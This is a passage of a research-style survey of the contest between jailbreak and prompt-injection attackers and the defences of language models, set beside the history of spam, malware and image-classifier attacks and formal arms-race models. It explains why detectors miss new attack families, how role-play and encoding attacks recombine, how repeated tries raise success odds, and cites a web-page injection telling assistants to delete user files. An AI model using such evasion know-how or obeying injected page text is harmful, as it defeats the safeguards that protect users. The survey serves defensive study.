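Sudden changes are a bigger problem for the self-trained detector. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automated attack that weren't in its data, and it caught only 12% of GCG attacks and 9% of AutoDAN attacks. A second system caught 59% and 40% by checking what a prompt does instead of how it looks. When a reply seems harmful, this system separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request, tries that part with ten other harmful requests, and raises an alarm if the replies cover at least five kinds of harm. It is better suited to finding new families than to routine filtering, because it has to wait for a harmful reply and costs more to run.

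The slow drift partly reflects how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts at random. Half the draws represented novices, who favoured prompts with the most total votes, and half represented experienced users, who favoured prompts gaining votes fastest. Total votes build up over time, so the simulated novices kept reusing older, popular prompts.

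The website may also have added few new prompts after May 2023. Shen and colleagues say it stopped updating then, though archived copies show vote counts until December. If so, much of the simulated change in the second half of the year came from votes shifting among old prompts, and the detector was tested on fewer new prompts than one would expect from the dates.

Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it. The 5.5% therefore estimates only how much a detector deteriorates as attack styles change. Attackers who could see which messages it blocked would probably get past it more often, as the rewording results on GPT-3.5 suggest.

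### What people were using in 2025 and 2026

Both of these dated collections of shared jailbreaks end in December 2023. Newer public evidence of real use consists mainly of snapshots and short comparisons, and none of it follows the same families from 2023 to 2026.

Gasmi and colleagues gathered 198 distinct attacks that people posted in English between January and May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% from security forums. They didn't monitor prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT, so these figures can't show whether sharing had moved back from websites to Discord.

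They rewrote each attack in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2% of attempts succeeded. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 69% for GPT-3.5 in early 2023, because the requests and judging were different, and some rewrites may have ruined attacks that would have worked as posted. An attack's chance of working at least once is also higher than its success rate per attempt. With 71 independent tries at 2% each, it would have a 76% chance of working at least once on a given model. The tries weren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be far above 2%.

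Attacks didn't carry over well from one developer's models to another's. Only about 17% of the rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. In 2023, by contrast, prompts written for ChatGPT had worked on several other companies' models. Developers' safeguards may have diverged since then, but the two studies used different tests. The newer paper's overall success rate of 2% is also inconsistent with its table sorting the same collection by risk, which gives rates of 11% and 17%.

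Researchers can study indirect prompt injection by looking at live and archived web pages. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that site owners, outside contributors and adversaries can all plant instructions in pages that models read. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns. According to SecurityWeek, the results included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. The hotel owner's instruction to praise the breakfast would probably count as search engine optimisation.

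The malicious category of prompt injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Without the number of pages, this percentage is little help in judging the size of the threat. The announcement describes the injections as mostly experiments or pranks by individual site authors, who weren't copying the advanced methods in recent research. One kind instructed AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought it unlikely to work.

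Injections are hard to count because text that looks like an attack may only be an example of one. Google found many such examples in research papers, educational posts and security articles. It left social media for a separate study. A scan for known patterns will also miss new ones, so it is better at tracking old attack families than at discovering new ones.

The evidence from criminal forums is less precise. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* reports that between July 2025 and July 2026, users of forums, Telegram channels and marketplaces were moving from single prompts to repeatable procedures that retry failed attempts and test several models. Bitsight sells security services and the article gives no counts, so it shows that these practices exist but not how common they are.

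### Do families die out?

Attack families show little sign of dying out, although individual prompts do. Stevens found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still circulating, including one advertised in a forum post since then, but some may no longer work on any current model. Role-play has lasted better as a technique, and it was part of the most common family in the 2025 exercise in Rome. In Gasmi and colleagues' tests, role-play succeeded in 3.5% of attempts and Base64, the encoding from the 2023 experiments, in 2.7%, compared with 2% for all techniques together.

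Attackers often reuse old techniques in new attacks. The second big cluster in Shen and colleagues' data, "Advanced", started on 8 February 2023, a month after "Basic". Its prompts combined role-play with false claims about special access and demands that the model always answer. They averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for "Basic". Attackers were therefore combining techniques months before the patch that Shen and colleagues measured.

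Automated methods also reuse earlier work. Peng and colleagues describe GPTFuzzer, which starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and generates variations on them. IRIS, from 2025, gives the earlier search methods GCG and AutoDAN an additional objective that penalises refusals. This copying with changes looks a lot like evolution, though the comparison may not hold.

Prompt injection also seems likely to last. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve it once and for all, because models keep gaining new sources of content and more freedom to act.

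All of this is evidence that attacks persist and recombine. Ten months of data from 2023 and separate snapshots from later years can't reveal whether attacks also cycle, falling out of use and later returning. Companies that run chatbots could look for cycling in their own records, but Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from testing on that traffic.

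## What happened in earlier contests over spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers?

Spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers have longer records of attack and defence than chat models. In all three contests, attackers and defenders responded to each other for years, as "arms race" implies, but the results were quite different. In the malware and image contests, most of the attacks and defences in the published record came from researchers, not criminals.

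### How spammers and filters took turns

Early spam filters followed simple rules, such as blocking any message that contained a listed word. Spammers responded by misspelling those words so that the filters no longer matched them but people could still read them.

Learned filters don't depend on a few forbidden words. The simplest kind gives every word a weight based on past mail and adds the weights up:

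$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is positive for words common in spam and negative for words common in ordinary mail. The filter blocks the message if $s$ is above zero. Misspelling one word no longer helps much, because the other words still count. But spammers can lower the score by adding words common in ordinary mail. If an advertisement scores 3, adding four such words with a weight of −1 each brings the score down to −1, and the whole advertisement gets through. Biggio and Roli report that spammers did this with "good words" guessed at random from a vocabulary. Researchers found in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes could fool such a filter and leave the message readable.

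In 2005, spammers started putting their text inside attached images, where filters that read only text couldn't find it. They sent large amounts of image spam in 2006 and 2007. Defenders stored a short fingerprint of each known spam image so that they could block copies, and they used optical character recognition to turn pictures of words back into text. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which made both methods less reliable. The noisy images looked like CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Defenders next trained classifiers on the images' visual features, so they no longer had to read the words. Image spam later declined, but spammers kept inventing other tricks. Biggio and Roli don't claim that the classifiers caused the decline.

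Spammers put text into images, which bypassed text filters rather than fooling them, much as an encoded request bypasses a screening model that can't read the code. Character recognition then made the old filters useful again by extracting the text from the images.

### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

Biggio and Roli use the spam contest to illustrate what they call the reactive cycle. An attacker studies the defence and designs an attack, the defender studies the attack and designs a countermeasure, and the attacker starts again. A defender who works this way is always at least one attack behind and fixes each weakness only after someone has suffered an attack.

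In the proactive cycle, the defender lists the threats that matter before releasing the system, simulates the attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process. For example, a team building a text filter in 2004 could have asked what a spammer might send that the filter would not check, and attachments would have been an obvious answer.

Simulating attacks can change which system a team chooses. Suppose filter A classifies 98% of ordinary mail correctly but only 40% of mail under a moderately strong attack, while filter B manages 95% and 85%. Filter A looks better if the team tests only ordinary mail. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against increasing attack strength instead of reporting one number.

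The proactive cycle is limited because a team can simulate only the attacks it thinks of. It may also simulate them badly, since a team that has spent a year on a defence has little incentive to make its own attack succeed. Both problems appeared repeatedly in research on image classifiers.

### Three malware detectors and the replies to them

Attackers who disguise malware must keep it working, while defenders must handle enormous numbers of files. The security company Kaspersky counted 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020, up from 21.6 million in 2018.

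*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) surveyed published attacks and defences and arranged some of them into sequences. The sequences start from PDFrate, which looks for malicious PDF files, Drebin, which looks for malicious Android apps, and a group of neural-network detectors.

| Detector | First attack | Reply | Next attack | Next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
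| PDFrate (first sequence) | Develop the disguise on a substitute detector | Several different classifiers vote | Hide malicious content in a harmless file | Analyse what the file's scripts would do |
| PDFrate (second sequence) | Mutate the file and test it repeatedly | Limit the number of tests, or use features that survive mutation | A more efficient search beats the limit | None listed |
| Drebin | Change a few influential features | Cap the weight of any one feature | Mutate the app, or insert harmless parts | Learn to spot mutations, or stop additions from lowering the score |
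| Neural networks | Follow the model's gradients | Train on the attacks | Mix several attacks | Train on mixtures |

The last reply in the Drebin row would also work against good-word attacks on spam filters. If every feature can only raise a file's suspicion score or leave it unchanged, an attacker gains nothing by adding innocent material. The attacker can still remove suspicious features, but that is harder when the malware needs them to work.

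None of these sequences ended in a clear win for the defenders. The final defences for Drebin and the script analysis for PDF files still raised many false alarms. Training neural networks on mixtures of attacks stopped a broad range of them, but other mixtures and attempts to imitate harmless files still worked. Li and colleagues conclude that defenders often need to know which changes an attacker can make, but rarely know this in practice.

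The sequences are also less reliable as history than they look. Li and colleagues write that the voting defence for PDFrate triggered the attack that hides malicious content in a harmless file. But they also report that the defence was tested against that attack, so the attack must already have existed. Some of the arrows therefore show only that one method beats another, not that it was developed in response. At least five of the papers in the sequences present both an attack and a defence, so the same people often worked on both.

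Many studies started no sequence. Li and colleagues list 17 that had "yet to trigger" further rounds: eight attacks on basic detectors, five defences, and four papers that introduced an attack and then defeated it. The sequences contain about the same number of studies. Researchers may have responded to some of the 17 since the survey. A defence may also have gone unanswered because it is good, or because nobody tried to attack it. One of the five defences won a 2019 competition organised by researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, although its designers knew nothing about the attack they would face.

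### Why tests of image defences missed the attacks

An image classifier can misidentify a picture of a cat after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In the standard version of the problem, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change to each value would affect the classifier's error, and then make many small changes that increase the error.

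Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defenses from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed that their defenses held up against white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that some inputs could still fool the classifier but its gradient no longer led attackers to them.

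Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so a gradient calculated on one run was a poor guide to the next. A third group passed the image through a computation so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues got around these with smooth approximations, averages over many random runs, and a reformulation that avoided the long computation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The table gives four examples.

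| Defence | Why the original test missed the weakness | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy after re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of colour values, plus training on attacks | The designers' special attack was weak | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | White-box attacks failed, and the designers credited hidden randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | The attack covered only a few random patterns | 32.8% | 0% |
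| Cleaning the image with a generative model | The designers thought attacking the whole system was impractical | 46% | 9% |

The results reported for the coarse coding had already contained a warning sign. An attacker who can see inside a model should do at least as well as one who can't, yet the coding's designers reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack and only 67% against examples made on a different model. Athalye and colleagues list several other warning signs, including an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on changes. Such an attack should always succeed, since it can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so a lower success rate means the attack is faulty.

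The two defences whose claims survived both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacks on itself. The better-known version, by Madry and colleagues, looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $\epsilon$ the limit on that change and $\ell$ the classifier's error. The inner part searches for the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. This builds the proactive cycle into training, but it works only as well as the search for attacks. For example, coarse coding combined with training on its designers' weak attack reached 30%, while adversarial training without the coding reached about 50%.

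The other defense held up partly because its designers had claimed so little. They reported 16% accuracy against changes about half the usual size, while the method of Madry and colleagues scored over 70% against changes of the same size.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Designers' tests then appeared to improve. Almost no designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample wasn't random,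 but they didn't drop any after seeing the results.

The designers had often reused an adaptive attack that someone else had built for a different defence. Some attacks optimised the wrong objective, so even a perfect search would not have fooled the classifier. Others were needlessly complicated and targeted every part of a defence when only one or two parts mattered. Tramèr and colleagues used consistently simpler attacks, but no single one would have beaten all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

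The attackers needed new techniques in 2018, but in 2020 they won with tools that everyone in the field already had. The second round therefore doesn't fit the claim that both sides keep improving. One of the thirteen defences destroyed gradients on purpose, two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained why this fails. A 2025 re-examination of twelve language-model defences had a similar result.

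### What adversarial training gained

Adversarial training has made real but slow progress. The best record is the public leaderboard RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), which runs the same attacks on every model. Its most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as frogs and ships. The first three rows below come from a late-2020 copy of the leaderboard. The last comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed 98 models published between 2018 and 2024.

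| Model | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best by 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The best score under attack rose by about 22 points from 2018 to 2020, but by only about 9 over the next four years. Some of the early gain came from more data. In 2020, the best model trained on additional pictures scored 65.9%, while the best one without them, which used the same network design, scored 57.1%. Two defences on the list that had appeared at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 scored below 0.3%, barely better than no defence.

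Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. In Bunzel's comparison, the best undefended classifier gets 99.5% right and the most robust model gets 93.6%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. This comparison is a little harsh because the two models have different designs. The robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 12 points below the best undefended classifier but 7.6 points below classifiers of the same or similar design, which is still a large loss for a model that may never be attacked.

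These scores are best read as upper limits, since a better attack could only lower them. The leaderboard's attacks are fixed and public, so designers could fit their defences to them. For this reason, the maintainers invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, according to the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*. The scores also apply only to small changes in colour values. Athalye and colleagues note that this kind of adversarial training gives limited protection when the attacker's changes are measured in another way. It also wasn't designed for physical changes, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

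### Why the outcomes differ

Nobody has solved spam, but most people now find it a tolerable nuisance. Malware detection remains contested, and image classifiers remain easy to fool by the standards of the researchers who attack them.

Part of the explanation is probably how much damage a miss does. If a spam filter misses one of a hundred spam messages, someone has to delete an advertisement. If a malware detector had missed 1% of the malicious files that Kaspersky counted in 2020, it would have let through about 334,000, and a single one can wreck a company's network. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable for a spam filter and too high for a malware detector. False alarms limit both kinds of defence, since a filter that catches all spam by blocking half of all mail is useless.

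Attackers' motives matter too. A spammer needs many people to read a message, so a trick that makes it illegible or expensive to send isn't worth using, even if it gets past the filter. Academics who attack image classifiers only need to show that an attack exists. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to rule out all of them. This makes the academic contest harder on defenders than many real ones. In another way it is much easier, because academic attackers publish their methods, which few malware authors do. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues both released their code, and Tramèr and colleagues also contacted the defences' designers before publishing.

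### Why language models may be harder

Real users attempt jailbreaks, as they did attacks on spam filters and malware detectors, but much of the jailbreak research grew out of the work on images. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the move to language models has made the problems worse. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had seen how often defences fail when they helped re-examine thirteen image defences.

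They argue first that the problems are harder to define. Everyone can agree when a classifier has called a cat a dog, but "harmful" has no formal definition. The limit of 8 steps per colour value also has no counterpart for prompts. Images needed a limit because the right answer depends on the picture, and if an attacker replaces the cat with a dog, the classifier is correct to answer "dog". Dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever the prompt looked like, so researchers let attackers write anything, which makes it unclear which attacks should count. For example, if a user types out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful even though the user has learned nothing from it.

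Jailbreaks are also harder to defend against than attacks on image classifiers, because adversarial training needs a good automatic search for attacks. With images, the search can follow a gradient because colour values can change by tiny amounts, but words can't be changed that way. Automated attacks on image classifiers reliably beat human ones, whereas evidence from 2024 showed people still finding the strongest attacks on language models. Developers therefore train language models mainly against attacks they already know. Attacks written by newer reasoning models may have since narrowed the gap between automated and human attacks.

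Evaluation is less reliable because a language model usually judges whether an attack worked. In an extreme example from Rando and colleagues, a developer uses the same judge as a filter and blocks every answer it labels unsafe. The defence would get a perfect score even if the judge missed unsafe answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

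In 2026, a longer version of *Position* appeared, titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". One objection it answers is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier has to get every picture right. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can break a harmful request into harmless questions, so it's hard even to define what the model must never do. Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but argue that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still give harmful answers to somebody who tries hard enough.

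Their evidence better supports the claim that progress is hard to measure than the claim in the new title. If OpenAI's latest model does refuse far more jailbreak attempts than its predecessor, that is some progress. The spam contest suggests that better average performance can be very valuable when each failure does little harm, but it is much less valuable if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

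Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrower, formally defined problems, as they did with images. For example, they could limit the attacker to adding a fixed number of words before a request. Researchers could then compare defences fairly, but a real attacker would have no reason to keep to the limit.

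## What do mathematical models of attack and defence predict?

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, and while there he began to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of an arms race has one equation for each side:

$$x' = ay - mx + g, \qquad y' = bx - ny + h.$$

Here, $x$ is the attackers' effort, $y$ is the defenders' effort, and a prime marks a rate of change. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's effort, $m$ and $n$ measure how tiring or expensive each side finds its own effort, and $g$ and $h$ represent motives that don't depend on the other side.

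Suppose $a = b = 0.5$ and the other four constants are 1. If both sides start from nothing, their efforts stay equal, so we can replace $y$ with $x$ and get $x' = 1 - 0.5x$. Effort on each side rises towards 2, where the costs balance the other terms. If $a = b = 1.2$, the equation becomes $x' = 1 + 0.2x$, and effort grows without limit because each side's reaction to the other outweighs its own costs.

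| Time | Effort on each side, $a = b = 0.5$ | Effort on each side, $a = b = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 268 |

In general, the race settles if $mn > ab$ and runs away if $ab > mn$.

Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his figures for France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When Richardson plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points lay close to a straight line sloping upwards, as the model predicts for a runaway arms race.

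There were only four data points, and other explanations would fit them too. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that military spending can grow exponentially for domestic reasons, such as a powerful arms industry, without either country reacting to the other. Most surveys of later research find little evidence that equations of this kind stay stable over time. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

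### What the terms could mean for jailbreaks

For a developer, $n$ could cover the cost of staff and computing, and the loss of customers when the model refuses too much. The developer's independent motive, $h$, could come from the law or fear of a scandal. Attackers' motive, $g$, could be curiosity or money, and $m$ could cover the boredom or closed accounts that discourage them.

The attackers' reaction, $a$, is harder to interpret. Richardson assumed that it was positive, since a country that sees its rival arming usually arms too. Some people who attack chatbots may also enjoy a harder target, but others will give up, which would make $a$ negative. Setting $a = -0.5$ and keeping the other values from the stable case gives an effort of 0.4 for attackers and 1.2 for defenders. With $a$ negative and $b$ positive, $ab$ is always below $mn$, so effort can't grow without limit, however strongly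 the two sides react. Whether better safeguards lead to escalation therefore depends partly on whether they provoke or discourage attackers, which Richardson's equations can't determine.

Adding participants can also change the result. Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose a developer faces two separate groups of attackers, with reactions of 0.8 and costs of 1 throughout. Against either group alone, $ab$ is 0.64 and the race settles. Against both, the developer reacts to their combined effort, so the relevant product doubles to 1.28 and the race escalates without limit.

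Nobody has measured effort well enough to test these predictions. Counting jailbreak prompts would give a failed prompt the same weight as a universal jailbreak, and counting hours would require records that attackers don't keep and developers don't publish. The equations also don't include a success rate, so the share of successful attacks could rise, fall or stay the same as both sides work harder.

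*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) models two sides that respond late, both to each other and to their own costs. By its formula, effort in the case with $a = b = 0.5$ settles at 2 only if the delay is below about 1.05 time units. With a longer delay, effort swings up and down ever more widely. This instability comes from the delayed response to costs, because the same race settles however long the delay if only the reactions to the other side are late. The model therefore doesn't show that slow patching by itself destabilises the contest.

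### Spam filtering as a game

Richardson described his equations as what people would do "if they did not stop to think", so they leave out the deliberate choices that game theory models. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which each side tries to get the best result for itself. A spammer gains something when a message gets through but loses something with each change to it. The spammer looks for the changes that will fool the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

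The filter can be designed using the same reasoning. For each message, it calculates which spam messages a spammer would have turned into that one and adds up their probabilities. A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message passes, so disguised spam tends to score just below the filter's threshold for spam. The filter can therefore treat messages in that range as more likely to be spam.

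Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could make at most about 20 changes per message.

| Spam messages | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94 of 481 | Not tested |
| Innocent words added | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

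The new filter achieved this while blocking no legitimate mail in the test with added words and only one legitimate message in the test with synonyms.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The filter was given the spammer's exact costs and method, and the spammer knew how the ordinary filter worked but didn't expect it to change. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that attackers don't have perfect knowledge of a classifier, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to fool it. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a black-box attacker, who has to learn from its replies.

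Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep playing, and the contest never settled. The spammer added words that the filter associated with legitimate email. The filter then learned from the latest messages that those words were common in spam, so the spammer switched to others. Once the old words had disappeared from spam, the filter again associated them with legitimate email, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two values.

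This is almost pure cycling, but the filter in the experiment learned each round's word weights from that round's messages alone. A filter that also kept its old examples might still have counted words that spammers had used two rounds earlier as signs of spam. Similarly, a developer that drops old jailbreaks from its tests may make it easier for them to work again.

### Why the order of moves matters

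The same attacks can succeed at different rates against the same filter, depending on whether the attacker or the defender sees the other's choice before choosing. Suppose a defender can set a filter to check thoroughly for either encoded requests or role-play, but not both, and an attacker has to use one of the two. Every attack gets through if the attacker sees the defender's choice first, none does if the defender sees the attacker's choice first, and half do if both choose at random without seeing the other's choice.

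A test against static attacks lets the defender move last. After a product is released, attackers study it, so they move last until the developer changes something. This difference alone could explain why a defence does well in its designers' tests and badly in use.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model spam filtering as a leader-follower game. The filter commits to its settings $w$, and the spammer sees them and responds with whatever messages $D$ are best for the spammer. If $R(w)$ is the set of best responses and $L$ is the filter's loss, the filter should solve

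$$\min_w \; \max_{D \in R(w)} L(w, D).$$

The maximum covers ties, in case several responses are equally good for the spammer but not for the filter.

A more pessimistic approach is to design the filter for the messages that would cause it the most errors, whether or not a spammer has any reason to send them. Brückner and Scheffer think this is often too cautious, because a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, not to maximize the filter's errors. Designing a filter for attacks that nobody wants to carry out can make it worse at stopping the attacks that people do attempt.

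Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, study games in which both sides move at once. Such games can have an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. But Brückner and Scheffer warn that playing the equilibrium is safe for a spam filter only if there is exactly one equilibrium, the spammer also plays it, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter in advance. Spammers can violate the last condition by sending test messages, and chatbot users do much the same whenever they try out a prompt.

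Adversarial training assumes that the attacker moves last, since the developer chooses the weights $\theta$ to limit the error $L$ from the most damaging change $\delta$. Reversing the order can only help the defender:

$$\max_\delta \min_\theta L(\theta, \delta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\delta L(\theta, \delta).$$

On the left side, the attacker commits first and the developer trains against that one attack, while on the right side the developer commits first. In the example of the filter with two possible checks, the left side is 0% and the right side is 100% if neither the attacker nor the developer can choose at random. The gap is usually smaller for a real classifier, but a developer who trains and tests against a fixed attack measures something closer to the left side.

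The objective on the right still assumes that the defence stays fixed once the attack begins. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies image classifiers that can respond during an attack. The attackers see only the classifier's decisions, so they have to send many related pictures, and a defender can look for that pattern. Attackers who learned from the responses could avoid detection and still make progress, so the defence then had to learn as well. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind are necessary but not sufficient.

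### When reacting is good enough

Security experts usually advise defenders to anticipate attacks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) argues that doing so forces attackers to spend more time and skill on finding new weaknesses. Benjamin Rubinstein, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier helped to prove a result that makes purely reactive defence look much better.

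In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues imagine a company that divides a fixed security budget among the steps an attacker could take, such as breaking into a web server and then moving to a database. Spending more on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. The company learns about each step only when an attacker uses it, but the attacker can see how the company has divided its budget before choosing an attack.

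After each attack, the company moves some money to the steps that the attacker used. It takes all past attacks into account, so it doesn't put everything into stopping the latest one. Barth and colleagues compare this company with one that knows every possible step in advance and chooses the best fixed division of the same budget. Over $T$ rounds, the attacker's average profit against the learning company exceeds the profit against the well-informed one by at most

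$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln |E|}{2T}} + \frac{B(\ln |E| + c)}{T},$$

where $B$ is the budget, $|E|$ the number of possible steps, and $c$ an average of how cheap the steps are to defend. With 100 steps and $c = 1$, the limit is about 21% of the budget after 100 rounds and 1.6% after 10,000. The company that only reacts ends up doing nearly as well as the one that knew everything at the start.

A company that learns from attacks can even do better than one that plans ahead on a bad guess. Suppose there are ten equally defensible targets and only one holds anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one will probably spread the budget evenly, and the attacker then gets ten times the return they would get against a planner who does know. The learning company finds out from the attacks which target is valuable.

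The proof requires the company to survive its mistakes, move money around freely and see how past attacks worked. It also assumes that each extra pound spent on defence raises the attacker's cost by the same amount. Barth and colleagues accept that this doesn't describe individual patches, which may do nothing until they are finished and then stop an attack completely. The proof also treats the rival company's defence as fixed. Barth and colleagues extend the result to a rival that changes its defence a limited number of times, but not to one that anticipates every move.

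Whether these conditions hold for a chatbot depends on the harm. A developer can let a few thousand rude poems through, learn from them and adjust. But if one answer could help somebody build a weapon, there may be no next round to apply the lesson. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks. Developers who publish a model's weights also don't meet the visibility condition, because they can't see what people do with their own copies.

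### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attacker who can easily repeat an attack doesn't need a clever strategy. If each try independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the earlier formula, $1 - (1-p)^N$, gives a 63% chance of at least one success in $N = 1{,}000$ tries. If the developer cuts $p$ to 0.0001, the attacker needs 10,000 tries for the same chance, so the improvement makes the attack ten times as long but doesn't prevent it.

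Closing accounts can help more. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of working and a 1% chance of getting the account closed instead. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is $0.001/(0.001+0.01)$, or about 9%, however patient the attacker is. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 61%. Much of the value of closing accounts therefore depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

The formula describes a single request. Researchers usually test a whole list, and applying the formula to the list's average success rate can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half the requests succeed 2% of the time on each try and the other half 0.01% of the time, for an average of about 1%. A thousand tries at each request would break almost all of the easy half and about 10% of the hard half, or 55% overall. Applying the formula to the average rate would predict that nearly all of them break.

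If requests vary widely enough in difficulty, the share still unbroken after $N$ tries can follow a power law, falling in proportion to $N^{-\nu}$ for some fixed exponent $\nu$. For example, if the requests' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the share still unbroken is exactly $1/(N+1)$, so $\nu$ is close to 1. Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeated sampling seemed to follow a power law. If that held, a developer could fit the curve to a few hundred tries and predict what would happen after many thousands.

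Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent rises with the number of tries. In this model, the success rates of different requests follow roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves fewer requests with extremely low success rates than a power law requires. With the numbers that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 tries and 1.5 at 10,000. Doubling the number of tries from 100 would therefore break about 30% of the remaining requests, while doubling it from 10,000 would break about 65%. A developer who fitted a power law with a fixed exponent to the early tries would overestimate how many requests keep failing.

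Some researchers have reported that the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially, which is faster than the power law. Biroli suggests that this may happen only because test lists are finite. Every finite list has a hardest request, and once only that request is left, the unbroken share falls exponentially, as the formula for a single request implies.

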